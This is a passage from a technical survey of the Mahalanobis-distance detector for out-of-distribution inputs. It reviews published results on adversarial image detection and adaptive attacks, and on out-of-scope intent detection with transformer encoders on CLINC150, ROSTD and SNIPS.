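The layer ensemble greatly improved the plain distance's results in 2018, but here it worsens them in every comparison. Even for the pair from the 2018 ablation, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) lists an AUROC of only 66.6% for the layer ensemble, while Lee and colleagues reported 99.1% with both additions. The two papers differ in the network and its training, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment is cleaner evidence because only the tuning changed.

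The ensemble can still be the right tool. On one set of near-OOD tests in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, its average AUROC is 91.8%, while the plausible alternatives score around 60 to 66%. It reaches 100% on far-OOD images. It also separates ordinary images from those that differ in appearance but not in class, with an AUROC of 99%. This pattern suggests that the ensemble is more sensitive to how an image was made than to what it shows. In a hospital that has just changed its equipment, that sensitivity might be useful or might cause many false alarms.

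The plain distance avoids the tuning problem, but its ranking against other detectors still varies. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues found the Mahalanobis detector well ahead of the energy score, while in Zhang and colleagues' results it trails even MSP. Such reversals depend partly on how the network was trained. Müller and Hein include two differently trained versions of ResNet-50. On one, the plain distance has an FPR95 of 49.5% and MSP 72.0%. On the other, trained with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, MSP has 54.0% and the plain distance 95.5%, no better than guessing. Normalizing the features lowers that 95.5% to 44.5%.

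Müller and Hein note that the field has mostly moved to using only the features just before the logits, so a "Mahalanobis" result in a later paper is usually the plain distance, without the 2018 layer ensemble.

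## Adversarial images and attackers who know the detector

The 2018 detector uses the same class means, tied covariance and layer scores for adversarial images as for OOD images. Only the examples used to set the layer weights and the size of the input perturbation change, from OOD images to attacked ones. This could work because an ordinary attack optimizes only for the label. It pushes the features across a decision boundary by a short route, which may end where training images seldom land. The early layers can also help. When Lee and colleagues used DeepFool to attack a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, early blocks often separated the attacked images from normal ones better than the final features did.

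### Four attacks and two rival detectors

Lee and colleagues tested four attacks, all with full access to the classifier. The first was FGSM, the one-step attack that they also used for tuning without OOD images. BIM (the basic iterative method) repeats FGSM's step many times, making a smaller change each time. DeepFool uses the geometry of the decision boundaries to find a nearby image with a different label. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for a misclassified image that is as close as possible to the original. It is much slower than FGSM and BIM but usually stronger. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, FGSM left 24% of the images correctly classified, while the other attacks each left fewer than 1%. On average, CW's largest change to any pixel was about a third the size of FGSM's.

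One rival detector, kernel density, measures how crowded the training data are around an input. If the classifier assigns the input to class $c$, and $X_c$ is the set of training images in that class, the score is

$$\text{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x_i \in X_c} k_\sigma(x_i, x), \qquad k_\sigma(x_i,x) \propto \exp\big(-\|f(x_i)-f(x)\|^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Each training image adds a small bump of width $\sigma$, and a low total marks the input as abnormal. Lee and colleagues combined this score with the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

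The other rival, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), uses the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ from an input to its $k$ nearest neighbors among normal examples. On a line, about half of the neighbors within a given radius lie within half that radius. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand does. The average of $\log(r_i/r_k)$ therefore approaches zero as the dimension rises, and its negative inverse estimates the dimension:

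$$\text{LID}(x) = -\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}$$

Normal data tend to lie near a low-dimensional surface. If an attack pushes an input off that surface, its neighbors are all at similar distances from it, and the estimated dimension rises. Both competing methods use Euclidean rather than Mahalanobis distance.

### Results against attackers who ignore the detector

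Lee and colleagues trained each detector on a tenth of the test images and evaluated it on the rest. The training examples included attacked images, normal images and normal images with random noise, which counted as normal so that the detector would not simply learn to flag noise. In one set of tests, the training and test images came from the same attack. In the other, the detector learned only from FGSM and then faced the other attacks. These are AUROCs for the ResNet:

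| ID set and attack | Kernel density, same attack | LID, same attack | Distance, same attack | Kernel density, FGSM only | LID, FGSM only | Distance, FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 82.3% | 96.3% | 99.6% | 16.2% | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 81.1% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 76.8% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 55.9% | 82.2% | 95.8% | 56.3% | 77.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100, CW | 77.4% | 78.7% | 91.8% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 91.0% |
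| SVHN, DeepFool | 89.7% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 84.3% | 67.3% | 72.2% |
| SVHN, CW | 76.6% | 88.2% | 92.2% | 67.9% | 76.6% | 86.7% |

Across both networks and all three image sets, the distance had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons when the detectors were trained on the attack they were tested on. When they were trained only on FGSM, it was highest in 17 of 18. The exception was DeepFool on SVHN, where training on FGSM instead of DeepFool lowered the distance's AUROC by more than 23 points, to below that of kernel density. For CW the drop was usually small. Training on an attack that takes little compute can therefore be enough, but, as with OOD images, not in every case.

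Kernel density's 16.2% against BIM is far worse than guessing because the combined score ranked most attacked images as more normal than real ones. BIM takes many steps, so it probably moves images far into the wrong class's region, where training images are dense and confidence is high.

The 2018 paper reports its best-known adversarial result, the gain over LID against CW, under two different metrics. The introduction gives it as a rise in true negative rate from 82.9% to 95.8%, while the results section and the table give it as a rise in AUROC from 82.2% to 95.8%. The difference matters because a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many inputs. For example, the FGSM-tuned distance had an AUROC of 95.5% on this ResNet but caught only 75.8% of SVHN images.

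The Mahalanobis detector scored lower in an independent test by Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023). In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, they used it as a baseline for their own detector, which tracks how far and in what direction each layer moves an input. After training on FGSM alone, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC against CW of 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 66.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.9% and 91.0% in the 2018 results. Karkar and colleagues used different networks, replaced the logistic regression with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), and included attacked images that did not fool the classifier. Any of these changes could explain part of the gap.

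### A white-box test with noise images

In all of these tests, the attacker fools the classifier but ignores the detector. In their supplement, Lee and colleagues added one test with an attacker who knows the detector's means and covariance. They generated images by minimizing the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen CIFAR-10 class, using either the final features or the features at the end of every block. The images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. They report that their detector separated these images from normal ones better than MSP, ODIN or LID did, and that the input perturbation helped a great deal. They concluded that the method is robust to such attacks.

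That conclusion is too strong, because the images did not have to resemble any real photograph. The test is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who wants a normal-looking picture to receive the wrong label. The attack also minimized the plain distance, while the detector perturbs the input before measuring the distance and then weights the layers. Outperforming three other detectors does not by itself show that a detector is hard to fool.

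An attacker may evade detection better by aiming for a typical distance than by minimizing it. If the features were exactly Gaussian in 512 dimensions, normal images would have an average squared distance of 512 from their class mean. An image with a distance near zero would be abnormally close, and a detector with trained layer weights could learn to flag it.

### Why fixed attacks give a false picture

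A year before the distance detector appeared, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had shown in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that such tests can mislead. They retested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but has neither the trained detector nor its training data. Attackers with full knowledge evaded all ten. On CIFAR-10, their altered images looked the same as the originals.

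Some of the detectors failed even against attackers who did not know about them. One, a small network that took an inner layer of the classifier as input, detected 99% of the images from simple attacks such as FGSM, but against CW it detected only 81% and also flagged 28% of normal images. Kernel density did worse. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals, which fits the 55.9% AUROC that Lee et al. later measured against CW. Kernel density held up better on handwritten digits, where evading it required almost twice as much distortion, enough for people to begin to notice. But an attacker who had only a separate 5% of the training data did just as well as one who knew the detector exactly.

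The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and flagged inputs whose predictions then varied. It still detected 60% of the adversarial images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They traced the failure to an objective that was hard to optimize, and with a better one they succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have seemed to withstand an adaptive attack.

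Carlini and Wagner therefore asked researchers to test new detectors with strong attacks, to show that attackers who know the detector fail to evade it, and to report the share of attacks caught when the detector flags only 1% of normal images. Lee and colleagues cite this paper as their source for the CW attack. They used a strong attack, but apart from the noise images, they did not test an attacker who knew the detector.

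Adaptive testing soon became common but was often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them with well-known tools, although almost all had come with adaptive tests. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own attack.

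The distance detector was not among the thirteen, but one of the attack techniques is directly relevant to it. The attacker alters an image until its features at some inner layer match those of an ordinary image from another class. The plain distance depends only on the features, so if the match is exact, the altered image gets the same score as the ordinary one. Matching the features at every block at once is harder, and only experiments can determine how large a change to the image that requires.

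### What robust detection would imply

Theory also gives reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Florian Tramèr showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that a robust detector can be converted into a robust classifier. The classifier and detector together form a system $G$ that returns either a label or a rejection. $G$ is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for an image $x$ with label $y$ if $G(x) = y$ and every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is either labeled $y$ or rejected.

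Now build a new classifier that never rejects. Given an input $\tilde x$, it searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\tilde x$ for one that $G$ accepts, and returns that image's label. Suppose that an attacker made $\tilde x$ by moving $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Two facts guarantee the right answer:

- The search will find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\tilde x$ and $G$ accepts it.
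- Whatever it finds is within $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ of $x$, so if $G$ accepts it, its label must be $y$.

For example, suppose $G$ rejects or mislabels 5% of normal images, and for another 10% an attacker can find an undetected adversarial image within $\varepsilon$. The new classifier then labels at least 85% of images correctly under any attack of size $\varepsilon/2$. Researchers have found robust classification very difficult, so a detector with near-perfect robustness would imply a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr applied this check to published detectors and found that the robustness claimed for most of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any known.

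The new classifier exists in principle but can't be run in practice, because an image has thousands of pixel values and no known method can search all the images around it in a reasonable time. The result therefore leaves open the possibility that fast, robust detectors exist where fast, robust classifiers do not. It is a reason to be suspicious of a detector, but showing that the detector fails still requires an actual attack.

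### Large changes that keep the label

An attack on the distance score itself came from Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. It reverses both parts of the usual definition. With $D$ for the size of the change, $F$ for the classifier and $y$ for the correct label, the two kinds of example are

$$\text{classical:}\;\; D(x,x') \le \varepsilon,\; F(x') \neq y \qquad\qquad \text{Borji:}\;\; D(x,x') > \varepsilon_l,\; F(x') = y$$

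Borji alters images so heavily that a person can no longer tell what they show, but the classifier keeps its original label. In a pilot, five people recognized only 8% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, while a ResNet-18 gave every one its original label with almost full confidence. Such images are closer to OOD inputs than to classical adversarial ones, in which a small change makes the label wrong, because the failure is misplaced confidence in an unrecognizable picture.

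Borji set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of normal images. MSP and the energy score detected none of the altered images, because the network was confident about all of them. The Mahalanobis distance on the final features detected 100% of the altered images, 98% of adversarial images from a standard iterative attack, and 70% of house numbers from SVHN.

Borji then made the attack take the distance into account, and detection fell from 100% to 0%. The attack still kept the label at least 99% of the time, and the changes to the images were as large as before. A second detector, with means and covariance fitted on separate data, also detected none of the images. Lee and colleagues had argued that knowing these parameters is a strong assumption, since computing them requires information about the training data. Borji's attack worked without the exact values, though it still relied on full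 access to the network.

A detector at an earlier layer still caught 22% of the images when the attack targeted only the final features, but detection at both layers fell to 0% when the attack targeted both. The attack also worked on a network trained to resist classical adversarial examples.

On a small vision transformer, the distance detected only 43% to 50% of the images with large changes and 1% of those with the smallest, even before the attack was adapted. Adapting the attack reduced detection to about zero here as well. The 100% detection on the ResNet therefore depended partly on that network's features.

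### An attacker who sees only the verdict

Karkar and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the Mahalanobis detector, and it was far less successful. They started with CW images that fooled a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 but that the detector had caught, and altered them further to get them past the detector while keeping the wrong label. This worked on only 25.7% of the images that the Mahalanobis detector had caught, and 16.5% of those that their own detector caught. When they trained the network to move inputs as little as possible from layer to layer, the figures fell to 12.9% and 6.8%.

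The two experiments differ in several ways that favor Borji's attacker:

| | Borji | Karkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker learns from the detector | How each small change affects the distance | Only whether the detector flagged the image |
| Final step of the detector | A threshold on the distance | A random forest, which has no useful gradient |
| Label the attack needs | The original, correct one | A wrong one |
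| Limit on the change | None, the change must be large | The attack tries to keep it small |

An attacker with access to the detector's distance can use gradient descent to reduce it. An attacker who sees only a yes or no has to find the boundary by trial and error, and Karkar and colleagues limited the number of trials. Borji's images also start with the label they need, and the attack can change them as much as it requires. A classical attacker has to move the features into another class without visibly changing the picture, which leaves less room to evade the detector too.

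So 25.7% is best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could hide. Karkar and colleagues also tried a second attack, designed with knowledge of which features the detector used, but reported its results only for their own detector. On the specially trained network, it hid 14% of the caught images, about twice as many as the first attack. They acknowledge that an attack designed for random forests would probably work better.

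The 25.7% also counts only images that the detector had originally caught. In the ordinary tests on this network, a somewhat stronger version of the Mahalanobis detector caught 83.5% of the successful CW images while flagging 12.4% of normal ones. If it missed a quarter of the CW images it had caught, it would still catch about 62% of the total.

Borji's 0% result does not settle the classical case either, because the task was different and the detector lacked the input perturbation and trained layer weights of the 2018 version. Neither experiment combined small changes, wrong labels and gradients through the complete detector, as a direct test would. Given how poorly other detectors did against proper attacks, it would be unwise to rely on the distance against an attacker with access to the network's weights.

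### Thresholds set on the fitting data

One detector in Borji's experiments, which used a separate covariance for each class, flagged every adapted image, but only because its threshold was poorly calibrated. Borji had set the threshold on the same images used to compute the means and covariances, and the detector's false-alarm rate on new normal images was 77% instead of 5%. After Borji reset the threshold on held-out images, the detector caught 0% of adapted images.

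This error is easy to make because a covariance matrix always fits the data it came from better than new data. If the features were ideal Gaussians, with 512 features and 5,000 images per class, a threshold that accepts 95% of the fitting images would wrongly flag nearly 60% of new ones from the same distribution. A tied covariance estimated from all 50,000 images would flag only about 7%. Real networks make this worse because their features also tend to fit the training images more tightly than new ones.

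### Recent claims of robustness

Some recent papers still propose detectors without testing them against adaptive attacks. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) add random noise to a medical image and flag the image if the classifier's prediction shifts too much. Across X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, the method caught on average 94.8% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of normal ones. They found the Mahalanobis detector less accurate and call it vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They say that nobody can craft an adaptive attack on their own method, but they did not test one.

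There are reasons to doubt that claim. Their attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, which leaves an image just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can easily change the label back. An attack that pushed the image further into the wrong class might survive the noise. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded a detector that relied on randomness by making images that fooled the network under many random settings at once.

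Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, instead look for a guarantee. They describe earlier detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, as heuristics that adaptive attackers routinely bypass. Their method uses a secret key to decide whether to round each pixel value up or down to a nearby prime number. It then compares an image's neighbors in this rounded space with its neighbors in the network's feature space. They argue that an attack disturbs the two spaces differently, and their tests include adaptive attackers.

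Tramèr's reduction implies that any such guarantee would be hard to achieve. A detection guarantee that held for every change up to a given size would also yield a classifier robust to every change of half that size. A secret key might make this easier, because the guarantee would then need to cover only changes an attacker can choose without knowing the key.

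## The distance score moves to text: intent detection

Intent detection has been one of the main tests of Lee and colleagues' distance score on text. The task is to work out what a user wants a chatbot or voice assistant to do. The assistant supports a fixed list of actions, called intents, and a classifier matches each request to one of them. The bank's message classifier described earlier is an intent detector with three intents. Users rarely know the whole list, so they ask for things that are not on it. If the classifier matches such a request to a listed intent, the assistant may carry out the wrong action.

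### Three datasets

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now called CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Another 1,200 requests fit none of the intents, and 1,000 of these are for testing. Paid crowd workers wrote both kinds, so an OOD request such as "how are my sports teams doing" resembles the normal ones in style and often in topic. OOD requests were hard to collect. Only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote in response to prompts meant to produce them fell outside all 150 intents.

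Early results on CLINC150 were poor. With a threshold on its confidence, a BERT classifier labeled 96.2% of normal requests correctly but caught only 52.3% of OOD requests. The threshold rejected at most 3.8% of normal requests, so a stricter one would have caught more OOD requests. Larson and colleagues also trained BERT to treat OOD requests as a 151st class. This caught 40.3% of them with 100 OOD training examples and 59.2% with 250.

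*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second dataset, ROSTD, which adds about 4,590 OOD sentences to an existing collection of requests on topics such as alarms and the weather. Annotators looked at examples of the known intents and wrote sentences that matched none of them, such as "fix a pot of coffee". Two other people checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. ROSTD has 12 known intents, or three in a coarse version that keeps only the top level of the labels.

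The third dataset, SNIPS, comes from the company that built the voice assistant software described in *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018). It has about 14,500 requests and only seven intents, such as asking for the weather or rating a book. Since it contains no OOD requests, researchers hide some intents during training and use them as the OOD class. The results depend on which intents they hide, and the test set has only 700 requests.

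### What pretraining changed

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured how well MSP detects OOD text with and without pretrained encoders. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, and took OOD inputs from five other collections, including newsgroup posts and image captions. The simplest classifier used a bag of words, which records which words a text contains but not their order. Others fed ready-made word vectors into a convolutional network, which processes short runs of words, or an LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time. The pretrained encoders included RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more data.

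| Classifier | Average AUROC of MSP | Normal reviews flagged when 95% of OOD texts are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| LSTM on word2vec vectors | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network on GloVe vectors | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| BERT, base size | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| BERT, large size | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa, large size | 88.7% | 43.0% |

(The last column reverses FPR95: it fixes the share of OOD inputs caught and counts the false alarms.)

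Several classifiers without pretraining were no better than guessing at detecting OOD texts. The bag-of-words model had an AUROC of only 17% on newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about posts on motorcycles or space than about film reviews. The pretrained encoders did far better, but even the best flagged almost a third of normal reviews to catch 95% of the OOD texts. RoBERTa had the highest AUROC but more false alarms than BERT.

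The reason pretraining helps is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues reject greater accuracy as the explanation. The amount of text cannot be the whole reason either, because GloVe vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion. The researchers suggest that the variety of the text and the pretraining task may both contribute.

### Why the distance works: directions with little variance

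Kamoi and Kobayashi worked out which part of the features the distance score relies on. Their experiments used images, but the algebra is the same for text.

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_d$ in the feature space, ordered by how much the training features vary along them. Here they are the eigenvectors of the tied covariance, and the variance along $u_i$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. In these terms, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$ is a plain sum:

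$$d_c^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\big(u_i^\top (f(x)-\hat\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations by which the input differs from the class mean in one direction. When each training input is measured from its own class mean, every term averages exactly one over the training data, so a direction with hardly any variance counts as much as the direction with the most. But an unfamiliar input may deviate much more than the training inputs do in the low-variance directions. A deviation of 0.5 adds only 0.06 to the sum where the variance is 4, but 25 where the variance is 0.01.

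Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether the distance detects outliers mainly through the narrow directions, using a ResNet with 512 features trained on CIFAR-10. The first nine principal components held about 70% of the variance. A classifier that used only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as one that used all 512, while one that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. But the 503 narrow directions were better for detecting the house numbers of SVHN. The distance over them had an AUROC of 94.1%, slightly better than the full distance, while the distance over the first nine had 88.1%.

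They call a sum over only some of the components a *partial* Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_{c,S}^2(x) = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\big(u_i^\top (f(x)-\hat\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The *marginal* distance is their version without class labels, which had matched the original on this pair of image sets. It uses the mean $\hat\mu$ of all the training features and the covariance $\hat\Sigma_{\text{all}}$ around that single mean:

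$$d_{\text{marg}}^2(x) = (f(x)-\hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma_{\text{all}}^{-1} (f(x)-\hat\mu)$$

If the distance uses information that the softmax doesn't, combining it with a softmax score should improve detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried this with ODIN, and detection usually improved. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with a detector tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, adding ODIN raised the AUROC of the original distance from 68.8% to 84.6%. But for a ResNet in the same test, adding ODIN lowered the AUROC of the marginal distance from 76.7% to 56.4%.

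### The distance on intent data

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) applied the distance to all three intent datasets. They trained each network only on the known intents and chose the training settings that gave the best intent classification. They then scored test requests by MSP or by the distance.

They also tested a simple version of Gangal and colleagues' likelihood ratio. This method trains one language model on the normal requests and a second on the same requests with some words replaced at random. The score is the difference between the two models' log probabilities for a request. The second model is supposed to capture general features such as common words, so that the difference reflects what the request is about.

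The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, averaged over ten runs.

| Network and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, MSP | 91.5% / 43.9% | 94.2% / 25.8% | 92.4% / 41.6% |
| Convolutional network, MSP | 94.1% / 24.4% | 95.2% / 32.5% | 93.7% / 20.2% |
| Convolutional network, distance | 95.2% / 27.8% | 98.1% / 7.8% | 87.1% / 37.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 91.4% / 39.9% | 97.7% / 9.3% | 83.5% / 58.1% |
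| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1% / 12.5% | 99.3% / 1.8% | 95.3% / 18.2% |
| RoBERTa, distance | 98.4% / 7.3% | 99.8% / 1.0% | 97.6% / 11.2% |

RoBERTa with the distance did best on every dataset. On CLINC150, replacing MSP with the distance cut the number of OOD requests RoBERTa accepted from about 125 to about 73 out of 1,000. The choice of encoder mattered about as much. BERT with the distance had an AUROC of 97.3% and an FPR95 of 12.5%, almost the same as RoBERTa with MSP. With the convolutional network on SNIPS, however, the distance did clearly worse than MSP.

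Even a bag of words reached 91.5% on CLINC150, compared with 54.2% for the film reviews. An intent classifier probably depends on words that show what a request is about, so its confidence drops when the words are unfamiliar. A classifier that only has to separate praise from criticism can stay confident on unfamiliar text, because words of praise appear almost everywhere.

Encoders also changed which datasets are difficult. Gangal and colleagues' LSTM classifier with MSP had an AUROC of 70.8% on ROSTD and 93.5% on SNIPS. They took this gap as a reason to prefer human-written OOD sentences to hidden intents. With RoBERTa, SNIPS is harder than ROSTD, which is nearly solved.

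The lead over earlier methods is smaller than the table suggests. Gangal and colleagues had a stronger version of the likelihood ratio, in which the first language model also receives the intent label. In their own tests, it reached 98.2% on ROSTD and 95.8% on SNIPS. RoBERTa with the distance is still ahead, but by less than two points on each. Its FPR95 on SNIPS also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points around an average of 11.2%.

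Podolskiy and colleagues also found that larger encoders did better on CLINC150, but size made little difference on ROSTD. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, made detection with MSP worse but hardly affected detection with the distance score. This makes the distance score convenient for assistants that have to run on a phone or a speaker.

These experiments used neither the input perturbation nor the layer ensemble of the 2018 detector. *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (2021) argues that neither addition carries over directly to intent classifiers. The lower and upper layers of these classifiers differ greatly, and applying the multi-layer distance unchanged made detection much worse. The paper proposes passing each layer's features through the tanh function, which maps every number to between −1 and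 1, and adding up the results before computing the distance.

### Class means at right angles

Podolskiy and colleagues then looked at how the fine-tuned features are arranged. In RoBERTa's features for CLINC150, the average cosine similarity between two class means was 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the means were nearly at right angles. Their lengths were almost equal, averaging 19.75 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Individual requests pointed in nearly the same direction as their class mean, with an average cosine of 0.96. The convolutional network's class means were less neatly arranged, with an average cosine of 0.35 and lengths that varied by about 6%.

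RoBERTa's class means are spread almost as far apart as possible. When $N$ vectors of equal length are as far apart as they can be, every pair has a cosine of $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.007 for 150 classes. With only a few classes, the means should point somewhat away from each other, as they did on SNIPS, where the average cosine was −0.16.

The narrow directions come from this geometry. The 150 class means span at most 150 dimensions, while the base size of RoBERTa has 768. Normal requests lie close to their class means, so they hardly vary in the remaining directions. Fine-tuning does not constrain unfamiliar requests in this way. When Podolskiy and colleagues plotted the separate terms of the distance for the CLINC150 test requests, the OOD requests stood out in the components beyond the 150th. The pattern was clear only for fine-tuned RoBERTa, not for RoBERTa before fine-tuning or for the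 convolutional network.

The argument works best for the marginal distance. With that distance, differences between the class means account for up to 149 components with large variance, and the later components contain only the small spread within classes. Subtracting each class's own mean first removes these differences, so the variance need not drop sharply at the 150th component. In practice, the original, marginal and partial distances performed about equally well, and all were far better than Euclidean distance. Performance fell least with the marginal distance when Podolskiy and colleagues reduced the training data.

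### Similar requests and wrong labels

Some of the worst errors on CLINC150 come from questionable labels. For example, the dataset marks "give me the weather forecast for today" as OOD even though weather is one of the 150 intents. An FPR95 of 7.3% therefore includes some requests that the assistant should have accepted.

Other errors are more serious. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message but none for reading one, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message". Training had not required the network to tell sending from reading, as with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. On SNIPS, detection was difficult when finding film screenings was a known intent and searching for creative works was a hidden one. Much of the variation between SNIPS runs comes from such splits.

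On ROSTD, the detector also flagged some normal requests because their wording differed from the training data. Podolskiy and colleagues consider requests with similar meanings the greatest remaining challenge, especially when an assistant supports only one of two related actions. They also warn that an encoder that overfits during classification training could lose the geometry that the distance depends on.

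### Detection without intent labels

The marginal distance needs no labels, but its encoder had been trained on labeled intents. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) used no labels at all in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. Their approach would allow detection for tasks without classes, such as summarization.

Their method starts from a pretrained BERT or RoBERTa with 12 layers. For each layer $\ell$ it computes the mean $\hat c_\ell$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_\ell$ of all the training texts, and then the marginal distance of an input:

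$$M_\ell(x) = (f_\ell(x)-\hat c_\ell)^\top \hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1}(f_\ell(x)-\hat c_\ell)$$

Each text is thereby reduced to 12 numbers. A one-class support vector machine, an older method that learns a boundary around normal data, combines them into one score. Unlike the logistic regression in the 2018 detector, it needs no abnormal examples. (The training objective printed in the paper is smallest when every layer weight is zero, so anyone reimplementing the method should use a standard one-class support vector machine, which is also what the experiments used.)

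Xu, Ren and colleagues also adapted the encoder without labels, in two ways. The first continues BERT's pretraining task of predicting hidden words on the normal texts. The second trains the encoder to tell normal texts from sentences from Wikipedia and books. They tested the method on CLINC150 and on film reviews against four of the collections that Hendrycks and colleagues had used.

| RoBERTa, no class labels | AUROC, film reviews | AUROC, CLINC150 |
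|---|---|---|
| Features of the best single layer | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| Euclidean distance at every layer | 99.5% | 56.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance at every layer | 99.8% | 78.6% |
| The same after both kinds of adaptation | 99.9% | 84.4% |

On the film reviews, the method without labels did better than RoBERTa with MSP and labels, which had averaged 88.7% AUROC on a slightly different mix of OOD texts. But on CLINC150, the best label-free detector reached 84.4%, while even a bag of words with intent labels reached 91.5%. Film reviews and image captions differ in style, vocabulary and subject, all of which a pretrained encoder already represents. CLINC150's OOD requests are written in the same style as the normal ones, so the detector has to know which differences in meaning separate intents, and the labels supply much of that information.

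The top layer of BERT worked best for film reviews, while the bottom layer, with the vectors of all the tokens averaged, worked best for CLINC150 but reached only 64.6%. This difference supports using all the layers when nobody knows what the OOD texts will look like. Some errors remained whichever features the detector used. All three detectors in one comparison classified "what oil is best for chicken" as normal, probably because it resembles requests for recipes.

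### When there are only a few examples per intent

A company setting up a new assistant may have only a handful of example requests for each intent. The distance score has trouble when training data is scarce, as Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) had found with images in *No True State-of-the-Art?*. With full training sets, the distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of 16 pairs of ID and OOD sets, but with a tenth of the training data, it did so on only 3. They attributed this to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix. However, their reduced training sets still had about 5,000 images or more for 512 features, so the matrix should have had an inverse. Worse features from a less well-trained network may also have contributed.

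With five sentences per intent, the tied covariance matrix has no inverse. It is computed from each example's deviation from its class mean. The five deviations in a class add up to zero, so any four determine the fifth, and each class contributes at most four independent directions. The 150 classes of CLINC150 therefore contribute at most 600, but RoBERTa's vectors have 768 dimensions. The estimated variance is zero along at least 168 directions, and the distance formula would divide by zero. For ROSTD, with 12 classes, the estimate covers at most 48 directions and leaves out at least 720.

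A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, omits the zero-variance directions from the sum. But OOD requests stand out mostly in directions where normal requests hardly vary, so the pseudoinverse may discard the most useful part of the score.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested whether a poor covariance estimate was causing the distance's poor few-shot performance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five requests per intent from ROSTD, 60 in all. With a covariance matrix estimated from the same 60 requests, the distance had an AUROC of 85.0% and an FPR95 of 75.4%. They then estimated the covariance from the full training set of about 30,000 requests, without changing the network. The AUROC rose to 98.9% and the FPR95 fell to 4.9%. The network had therefore learned good features from 60 requests, but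 that was too few to estimate the covariance of those features well. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 requests.

In practice those extra requests are not available, so Talur and colleagues correct the estimate by *shrinkage*. This mixes the estimated covariance with a much simpler matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrink}} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\text{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

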